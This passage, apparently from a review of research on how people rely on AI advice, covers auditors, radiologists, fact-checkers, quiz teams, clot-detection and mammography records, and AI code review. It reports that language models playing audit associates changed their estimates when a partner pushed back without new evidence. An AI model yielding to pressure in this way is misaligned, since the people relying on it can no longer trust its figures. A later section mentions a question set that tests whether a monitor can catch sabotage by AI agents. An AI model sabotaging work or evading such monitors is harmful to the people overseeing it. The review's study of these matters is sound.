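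Some auditors read that the partner in charge considered earlier audits too sceptical, and others read that the partner considered them not sceptical enough. They also read that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who read that the tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference. Auditors who read that the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

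The researchers attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. They also think auditors with the sophisticated tool expected the partner to judge them more favourably if they reached the client's preferred conclusion. The tool's prestige seems to have made a convenient conclusion easier to defend, which goes beyond simply believing a wrong output.

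The result complicates any plan to reduce under-reliance by telling auditors how advanced their systems are. More confidence in the AI system would have led to larger corrections in the loan-loss case, because the system's evidence contradicted the client, but confidence in the tool made auditors more lenient in the business-unit case.

Auditors can also argue with tools based on language models. Wang had language models play a senior associate on an audit team and estimate figures in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as its allowance for unpaid bills. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Across 12 model configurations, the models generally changed their estimates when the challenge came from the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer at another firm, but most resisted when it came from the client's finance chief.

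An audit partner who dislikes an AI system's finding may not need to overrule it, because she can tell the system it is wrong and record its revised answer. The file would then show that the auditor and the AI agreed, even though she had in effect dismissed the original finding. This would not always produce a more lenient figure, because some models revised their estimates only in the more conservative direction. Wang recommends allowing revisions only in response to new evidence.

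### What regulators worry about

Regulators have mostly warned against relying on AI too much. Steven Harris of the PCAOB raised this concern in a 2017 speech cited in the 2019 loan-loss paper. According to Wang, Britain's Financial Reporting Council asks people who review AI output to be sceptical and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily. At discussions held by the international body that sets auditing standards, participants treated human oversight as non-negotiable.

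Some evidence supports the concern. Wang cites research in which people showed automation bias towards evidence from blockchain records, and interviews in which audited companies described auditors deferring to their tools. Auditors also rely both too much and too little on human specialists. Commerford and Holman note that some studies find that auditors accept specialists' conclusions without testing the underlying assumptions, while others find that they ignore specialists' work.

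A general instruction to be sceptical of AI may not help much with either problem. In the loan-loss and insurance cases, being sceptical of only the AI system meant being less sceptical of the client. The instruction would be safer if it also required auditors to test management's assumptions as rigorously as the specialist's. The PCAOB's criticism of auditors who disregard human specialists is consistent with such a requirement.

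### From a proposed adjustment to investors' losses

The experiments that gave auditors identical evidence from either a person or an AI system are good tests of algorithm aversion. The researchers also described both sources as equally legitimate, which makes it harder to attribute the auditors' smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI to a real difference in quality.

It is harder to establish whether the auditors under-relied on the AI system, because the right adjustment is unknown. If the correct figure in the loan-loss case was $20 million, auditors who had the AI system's evidence and a structured bank process proposed far too little. If it was $11 million, they were about right, and those who had heard from a person proposed too much. The bank's selective use of price data makes the larger figure more plausible but does not prove that the specialist's estimate was correct.

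In all these cases, the specialist gave a less favourable figure than management's, so aversion to AI always favoured the client. If an AI system had wrongly endorsed management's estimate, that aversion might have led auditors to investigate further and catch the error. None of the experiments on AI specialists included bad AI evidence, so they can't show how well auditors tell good evidence from bad.

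Commerford and colleagues conclude that aversion could be costly for people who rely on financial statements. Several steps separate a smaller proposed adjustment in the experiments from a loss to an investor. A senior auditor only recommends an adjustment, and partners may change it before negotiating with the client. Any remaining error must also be large enough to mislead investors. The $8.6 million gap in the loan-loss case could shrink or disappear during these steps, or it could remain if a partner shares the senior's doubts.

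Participants also had less at stake than auditors on a real engagement, who can face inspections and lawsuits if they ignore contrary evidence. These risks might reduce aversion to AI in practice, but they have not stopped auditors from disregarding human specialists.

The experiments may also be dated. Only 4% of the participants in the 2019 version of the loan-loss study had used AI on an audit, and its researchers warned that reactions might change as the technology became familiar. AI has since become more common, and in a survey reported by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), half of finance leaders said that it had improved the quality of their latest audit. Familiarity could reduce aversion or, if auditors see the systems make mistakes, increase it. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because each auditor made a single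 judgement and never learned whether it was right.

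## Experiments with radiologists, fact-checkers and people checking AI answers

In the experiments with auditors, nobody knew the right adjustment, so it was unclear how much the auditors should have relied on the AI system. When researchers have reference answers for many similar cases, they can work out how much weight people should have given the AI's output and compare that with the weight they actually gave it.

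Earlier studies often measured only whether people with AI were more accurate than people or AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That average can't show whether people relied on the AI too little, too much or in the wrong cases.

### Giving evidence its proper weight

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow with odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3.

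new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Suppose half of the patients sent for a scan have a certain disease. A radiologist looks at one scan and puts the probability at 25%, or odds of 1/3. An AI system with a good record puts it at 90%, or odds of 9. Since the odds were even before anyone looked, the AI's figure is evidence with a strength of 9. If that evidence is independent of what the radiologist noticed, her new odds should be 1/3 × 9 = 3, a probability of 75%.

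A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9, instead of by 9. Her odds rise from 1/3 to 1, which takes her probability from 25% to 50%. Giving the AI its proper weight would have taken it to 75%.

Economists write this with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

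For an ideal reader with independent evidence, b and d are both 1. In the example, b is 0.5 and d is 1.

### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for professional radiologists. The 227 participants read old chest X-rays from Stanford's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

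The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system that uses only the image. One group assessed each patient once. Another assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. A third assessed 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without AI.

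Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the reference. Accuracy in this study means agreement with those specialists. The main results held when the researchers built the reference in several other ways.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If one patient had a condition and another did not, CheXpert gave the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have raised this to 88%.

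Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average it did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate, and it slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Bonuses for accuracy did not significantly change these effects.

The average combines gains and losses. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure, but did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

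Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors, one of which is underweighting the AI. In the best-fitting model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at about 40% instead of 75%.

The AI made some judgements worse because radiologists treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Radiologists also underweighted the AI's evidence. This wastes useful evidence but can't explain the harm, because someone who adjusts her judgement too little in the right direction may fail to correct a mistake but won't create a new one.

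Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's scan and estimates a 50% probability that the patient has the condition, while the AI estimates 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate. If the radiologist treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 79%. Even with a weight of 0.26, it rises to 59%. But the AI probably detected the same shadow and judged it less worrying, so its estimate should usually lower hers.

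The radiologists' behaviour fits this pattern. On average, they raised their estimates in response to AI probabilities between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered hers. The table groups their judgements by what would happen if they treated the AI's evidence as independent. The error is the difference, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the reference.

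| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of judgements | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by how often they occurred, these changes almost exactly cancel.

When the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's, the ideal weight on it is below 1, so the gap between the radiologists' 0.26 and 1 is not all under-reliance. But two alternative models, which include only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information, give weights of 0.25 and 0.53. Both fit the data less well, though they also suggest that the radiologists made too little use of the AI.

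Persuading these radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. They would gain more from its good predictions, but they would also move further in the wrong direction when they misread the figure it gave. Open distrust does not seem to have been the main problem, since only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. They might do better if they knew what the AI's prediction was based on, so that they could tell whether it added new information.

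Given these errors, the best arrangement usually assigns a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The researchers calculated this for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would show them the prediction much more often.

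The study did not test whether training or experience would reduce either error, though hospital records of longer use provide some evidence on this. CheXpert is also old and gave only probabilities, whereas the system in the British screening study marked a suspicious spot that readers could inspect.

### When following the AI would have been better

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, uses a simpler benchmark, which is whether people would have been right more often by just following the AI. This comparison is the basis for its recommendation, discussed earlier, to automate the cases in which the AI is confident.

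In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The statements came from a database in which about 65% were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. GPT-4o had no internet access, and the researchers had adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, with a chance of a further $20, and learned the right answer after every statement.

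They then estimated a function:

V(x) = the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI's probability that it is true is x

Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x when x is above 50%, and 1 − x when x is below 50%. If V(x) is lower than this probability, people are underusing the AI's prediction.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw it, V(x) |
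|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, giving a probability between about 33% and 69%, and less accurate when it was confident. Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%, so the usual comparison of total accuracy would have missed both differences.

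The function also shows how to divide the work so that the AI and people each handle the cases on which they are better. The AI would decide every statement outside the range from 33% to 69%, and people would decide the rest. In September 2024, the researchers tested this and other arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. The figure for the AI alone comes from the first experiment.

| Arrangement | Correct |
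|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI confidence levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

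When people make every decision, seeing the AI's prediction helps them considerably. But when the AI handles the cases it is confident about, showing people its prediction on the rest adds only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This resembles the radiology result, in which the best policy rarely had a radiologist and the AI work on the same case.

Estimating V(x) requires only records of the AI's probability, the person's decision and the correct answer. An employer could in principle use V(x) to decide which flags staff should be able to overrule. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is not quite true. Statements on which the AI was confident also seem to have been slightly easier for people, and people working without AI did 1.6 points better than the first experiment had predicted. The other predictions were closer, except that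 accuracy fell 1.2 points between the two experiments when people saw the AI's probability for every statement.

### Overconfidence can look like distrust

People can give an AI too little influence because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. The radiologist who starts at 25% and sees an AI figure of 90% ends up at 50% if her weight on the AI is b = 0.5 and her weight on her own evidence is d = 1. She also ends up at 50% with b = 0.8 and d = 1.6, but then she gives the AI most of the weight it deserves, and the main problem is that she counts her own evidence too heavily.

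The weights of 0.8 and 1.6 are estimates for the fact-checkers. To separate the effect of underweighting the AI from that of overconfidence, the researchers used the answers people gave without AI to estimate how much they knew by themselves. They then measured how strongly people who saw the AI's predictions reacted to their own information and to the AI's. Correcting only the underweighting of the AI would have raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2.

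Participants' probabilities also suggested overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true.

These fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own judgment was a bigger problem than their lack of trust in the AI. Showing them how often they were wrong when they felt certain seems more promising than trying to build that trust, though they remained overconfident even when shown the correct answer after each statement.

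The radiologists did the opposite, underweighting the AI without overweighting their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess based on two studies that also differed in task, AI system and estimation method. It would fit Logg and colleagues' finding that national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source.

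The fact-checkers also put in somewhat less effort when the AI was more confident, as people worried about over-reliance expect. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Overall, this barely reduced the quality of their own information. The reduction was larger for statements that the AI rated as probably false, where the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

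### The same reluctance with a better AI

A habit that stays the same can do more harm as AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen if people responded to newer models' probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They used a sample of 5,000 statements and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
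| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under that split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say raises accuracy by 0.8 points over the AI alone with GPT-4o, but lowers it by 3.4 points with the newer model. Carefully dividing the work between people and the newer model still helps, but only by about 0.3 points, because its confidence is rarely low.

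These are projections, and people who noticed that a model was nearly always right might start to follow it more closely or stop checking altogether. Participants learned slowly in the experiments on early errors, which suggests that people would adjust late.

### Teams that rarely missed a correct answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found much less under-reliance when people worked with AI in a quiz. In two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

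According to Gor and colleagues, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and the AI misled them 1.7% of the time. These percentages have different denominators. A team had a chance to be helped when its first answer was wrong and at least one AI system's output contained the right answer. This happened 998 times, and the teams kept their wrong answer in about 39 of those cases. Switching to another wrong answer did not count as a missed chance.

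Teams abandoned 1.7% of their correct first answers, about 11 of 666. The paper's formula limits this rate to cases in which at least one AI system was wrong, but its counts appear to include many in which both were right and so could not have misled the team. When neither AI system supported a team's correct answer, the team abandoned it in about 8 of 62 cases (13%). The rates are also uncertain because their two denominators add up to 1,664, although the paper reports only 1,440 answers and no answer belongs in both.

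Even so, 3.9% is far below the rate in the hotel-review experiment, where participants with plain advice failed to switch to the correct answer about 70% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from how sure people were at the start. The table divides the quiz teams' 998 chances in two ways, with the numbers of misses calculated from the reported rates.

| Situation | Chances to be helped | Missed |
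|---|---|---|
| Team was unsure of its answer | 820 | 9 (1.1%) |
| Team was confident | 178 | 30 (16.9%) |
| Neither AI system repeated the team's wrong answer | 967 | 19 (2.0%) |
| One AI system repeated it | 31 | 20 (64.5%) |

The team was unsure or had no answer in four out of five cases, so it had little reason to reject the AI's answer. An auditor or radiologist reviewing a flag has usually formed a view, so the 16.9% figure is a better guide to checking work than the 3.9% figure.

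Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But sticking with an answer that an AI system has also reached can be sensible. By the paper's counts, when one AI system agreed with the team and the other did not, the team was right at least 183 times and the dissenting system only 31 times. The misses largely came from following a rule that was usually right. They would matter more for an AI overseer whose job is to catch the rare errors that everyone else has accepted.

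On some questions, the AI systems could answer on their own unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI systems on. They muted later than was ideal 73% of the time, so keeping a poor system on too long was a more common mistake than muting a good one too early. One strong team muted too much and lost points.

The low miss rate may not carry over to other work. Quiz players discuss each answer with teammates, can often recognise the right answer when they see it, and lose little by trying the AI's suggestion. The question writers also looked for questions on which people and AI would fail in different ways.

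### When the AI is unsure and people are too

Selective automation sends people the cases on which the AI is least confident. This worked for fact-checking because people outperformed the AI on those cases, but they may not in other tasks.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of three to five people 49.9%. Choosing between the AI's answer and the majority's according to how confident each was raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

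Xu and colleagues selected a subset of 191 questions on which the AI was least confident within each source. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each answer. On the 122 questions reserved for testing, people alone scored 28.4%, the AI alone 37.7%, and people with the AI's answers 38.3%.

The last difference amounts to less than one question in 122. The questions that participants got right and the AI got wrong must therefore have only slightly outnumbered those that participants got wrong and the AI got right. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy over working alone by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the second increase could have been due to chance. The help thus reduced under-reliance without clearly improving people's ability to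 catch errors.

Participants also tended to focus on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, so a person can follow an AI too closely and still miss a correct answer in its output.

The comparison with the fact-checkers shows why an AI's low confidence is not enough reason to call in a person. When GPT-4o was 50% confident, people with web access were right 62% of the time, but on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people working alone did worse than the model. Before sending uncertain cases to staff, an employer needs to know how well staff perform on those cases, which V(x) would show.

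Three of the question sets involved detecting deception, which is close to the work of an AI overseer. On these, the AI's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person. People and the AI still noticed different things. In one set, people were better at recognising social manipulation and the AI at recognising technical threats. In another, which tests whether a monitor can spot sabotage by AI agents, people caught signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

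Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on questions about deception. The AI had divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

The participants were not experts, and the study had about a 5% chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain. Specialists might contribute more on the science questions, some of which are written for people with advanced training.

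### Correct answers marked as wrong

All of these studies need a trusted set of answers. If the people who wrote those answers made mistakes, a correct AI answer can count as an error.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own. Suppose an AI system solves 98 of 100 such problems, but markers count three of its correct answers as wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. Its apparent error rate would rise from 2% to 5%.

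Errors of this kind affected the fact-checking study. Its researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous on 12. If that small sample is typical, the model's real error rate was about 5% rather than the measured 13.6%, and leaving the final decision to people may reduce accuracy more than projected.

Errors in the reference answers matter more when the AI system is more accurate. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the AI never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If the AI is wrong on 20% of 1,000 questions, about 240 of its answers will be marked wrong, including 40 that are correct. If it is wrong on only 1%, about 60 will be marked wrong, including 50 that are correct.

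Errors in the reference can also hide under-reliance. If a reviewer rejects a correct AI answer that the reference wrongly marks as an error, the study counts the rejection as appropriate reliance. In the radiology study, the reference is the opinion of five specialists. If the AI correctly detected a condition that all five missed, a radiologist who overruled it would be scored as correct.

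## Records from hospitals, code review and alarm systems

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment read old X-rays, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Records of systems in daily use cover real patients and real software, often over several years, so they can show whether people accept more flags as they gain experience. But employers rarely choose at random who works with an AI system, so it is hard to separate the system's effects from those of other changes in the same period. Staff also seldom follow up the flags they dismiss, so researchers usually learn only whether the accepted flags were correct.

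### An AI system that looks for blood clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. To find one, a radiologist looks through hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in blood vessels that should appear white.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of an AI system to detect clots at a large American health system. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites began using the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data include its readings for 53,880 scans. When the AI detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the queue and the radiologist sees an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. But nearly all alerts reached the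 typical radiologist after they had opened the scan, so the AI worked mainly as a second opinion.

The average radiologist agreed with the AI on 97% of scans where it found no clot and 84% of scans where it flagged one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative readings more readily than positive ones. But a gap of this kind would appear even if the radiologists had never seen the AI's readings, because most patients have no clot. Out of every 1,000 scans, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in about 89 scans, and neither did in 878. Only the AI found a clot in 17 scans, and only the radiologist did in 16. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, but the first made up 16% of the AI's 106 positive readings and the second less than 2% of its 894 negative ones.

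### Whether the rejected flags were real

The study has no independent check on who was right. The best clue comes from patients who had another scan within 30 days. The reported percentages imply that only 26 of the patients with a rejected flag (about 5%) had one. On that second scan, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in 8 patients (30.8%), neither found one in 17 (65.4%), and only the radiologist found one in the remaining patient.

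This doesn't mean that 31% of the rejected flags were correct. Doctors are more likely to order a second scan for patients who still seem ill, and those patients are more likely to have a clot. A new clot can also form within 30 days, and an old one can dissolve. The AI also read the second scan, and its result may have influenced the radiologist.

Other researchers have had experts reread scans on which an AI system found a clot that the radiologist's report did not mention. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covered patients with a suspected clot. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* and *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* covered scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The figures for the first two audits are calculated from their reported errors.

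| Scans | AI findings missing from the report | Real on second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected clot (3,316 patients) | 62 | 60 |
| Heart (1,534 scans) | 15 | 10 |
| Abdomen | 7 | 3 |

In the largest audit, the AI was nearly always right, but it missed 23 clots that the radiologists had reported. The radiologists in the two larger audits had not seen the AI's findings, so they had overlooked the clots that only the AI found rather than rejected its flags. If they had seen the flags, they would probably have accepted the obvious clots and rejected mainly the doubtful ones. The share of real clots is therefore likely to be lower among flags that a radiologist has examined and rejected.

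### Learning or growing deference

Radiologists at the American hospitals rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% in the second, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Whatever the cause, their early scepticism did not become a lasting refusal to accept the AI's findings.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have gradually stopped examining the flags critically. Suppose the AI was equally precise in both years. If 88% of its flags were correct, as the second-year decisions imply, then at least 18 of every 30 rejections in the first year were mistakes. If only 70% were correct, as the first-year decisions imply, then at least 18 of every 88 flags that radiologists accepted in the second year were false alarms, and some patients may have taken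 blood thinners they did not need.

Specialists could settle the question by re-reading a sample of flagged scans from each year without knowing what the original radiologist had decided. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. Throughout the period, radiologists continued to diagnose clots in 2–3% of the scans that the AI had read as negative. If they had begun to defer to the AI, they should have overruled its negative readings less often too. The steady rate is some evidence against deference, but it also fits a third explanation the researchers mention, fear of being sued over a missed clot. A radiologist with that fear would accept the AI's positive readings and still overrule its negative ones.

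The researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans with a diagnosis. If the AI flagged about 10.7% of scans every year, the fall in rejections should have added roughly two diagnoses per 100 scans. Monthly variation could have hidden an increase of this size, because the share ranged from 7% to 14%. Alternatively, the flags may have changed and come to match what radiologists would have found anyway.

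While rejections were falling, the developer also integrated the alerts more closely with radiologists' software, five more sites adopted the system, and some radiologists joined or left. The yearly rates therefore cover a changing group of radiologists and can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Emergency patients made up a growing share of the scans, but this is less likely to explain the decline because rejections fell just as sharply among emergency scans alone.

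The same problem affects the results for patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% afterward, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. The Covid-19 pandemic began a few months after the first sites adopted the system, so the records are not good evidence that the AI harmed patients or that it helped them.

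### Radiologists who reject half the flags

After five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then returned to independent judgement.

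Chance could account for much of this. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag, about 9% of those who saw seven flags would reject three or more. The radiologists at the 95th percentile also differ from year to year, so the rebound doesn't show that any one sceptic lost faith in the AI again.

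Rejection also varied with how often radiologists looked at the AI's evidence. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert, then divided them into four groups.

| Average share of alerts inspected | Flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 19% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often were finding reasons to doubt it. If so, the 19% rejection rate in both groups reflects neglect in one and careful checking in the other. Women rejected fewer flags than men (11.6% versus 18.0%), and years of experience made no clear difference.

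### Breast scans flagged by people and by AI

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compare how radiologists in a Swedish screening trial treated flags from people and from an AI system. Two radiologists and the AI independently read the scans of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, a panel discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for tests.

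| Who flagged the scan | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| AI and two radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

When only one radiologist had flagged a scan, the panel recalled the woman three times as often as when only the AI had flagged it. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI.

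Whether the panel should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged depends on how many of the 1,800 it dismissed had cancer. If none did, the panel recalled the right 86, and its mistake was to recall too many of the women whom radiologists had flagged. Even 1% would mean 18 missed cancers, almost as many as the panel found by recalling the 86. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to look for such cancers once enough time had passed. In the British screening study, which had this follow-up, readers overruled some of the AI's recalls, and about 4% of those women had cancer.

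Radiologists in Germany's screening programme also dismissed just over half of the AI warnings they were shown. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that warned radiologists about suspicious scans. It displayed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings displayed, a good yield despite the dismissals. These counts do not show how many of the 1,156 dismissed warnings were correct.

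### AI comments on code

In code review, developers read and comment on a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. AI systems now leave many of these comments. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company. In July and August 2026 they also surveyed 2,590 others, about 9% of those invited.

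Of the respondents who answered the question, 45% said that authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. When asked about unanswered comments that needed a response, 23% reported seeing them. The gap suggests that many of the comments authors ignored did not need an answer. Of the respondents, 42% saw nitpicking AI comments at least half the time, and 35% saw inaccurate ones that often. Authors may also fix a fault without replying, so an unanswered comment has not always been dismissed.

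In an interview, one developer blamed the first versions of the review bot, saying they were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it." The experiments on early errors followed people for a few days at most, so they could not test whether a bad first impression lasts longer than that. But this is one person's explanation of how colleagues behave, from someone who had found AI review unhelpful. The study did not compare developers who had used the early versions with those who had not, so we can't tell from it whether the noise had a lasting effect.

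The survey gives little sign that reviewers generally refuse to read AI comments. When AI comments appeared on changes they were reviewing, 89% of respondents had checked whether the comments were valid, 51% had endorsed or expanded on useful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. But people may describe their own habits too favourably, whereas the 45% figure is about what other people do.

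These developers also worried about over-reliance. After relying on AI, 46% feared at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. One interviewee described AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense, and said that authors who followed them introduced new faults.

Developers often have good reasons to reject an AI review comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied how developers respond to these comments and found that the most common reason for not adopting one was that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose. Core developers, who know a project best, accounted for 81 of these 112 cases. Incorrect suggestions accounted for 12.6% of cases for Cursor, 14% for Copilot and 20.6% for Codex. A developer who calls a design intentional may still be defending a mistake, and readers can't tell from the comment thread alone.

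Low response rates can also be misleading because developers have little reason to correct code they are about to abandon. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers addressed only 17 of 570 comments (3.0%) from one AI tool on proposed changes that never became part of the program.

### Why developers abandon security scanners

Security scanners search source code for vulnerabilities without running it. They have been used for much longer than AI code review, so there is more research on what happens when developers lose patience with them. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on these tools. More than two-thirds mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poorly presented results, the next most common complaint. Other complaints included slow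 setup, having to fix each fault manually, and interruptions to other work.

Many of the papers describe a similar pattern, in which an organisation chooses a scanner and sets it up, but the scanner needs regular attention and becomes a burden. According to some, developers then use it less and less until it no longer serves its purpose. The review counts how many papers mention each problem, not how many developers stop using a scanner or how many real vulnerabilities they miss as a result.

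Some of the ways developers handle false positives can make a mistaken dismissal permanent. For example, a developer who decides that a finding is false can add it to an ignore list so that the scanner doesn't report it again. This saves time if the developer is right, but a real vulnerability dismissed this way will be missing from later reports, where a better-informed colleague or a less busy developer might have recognized it.

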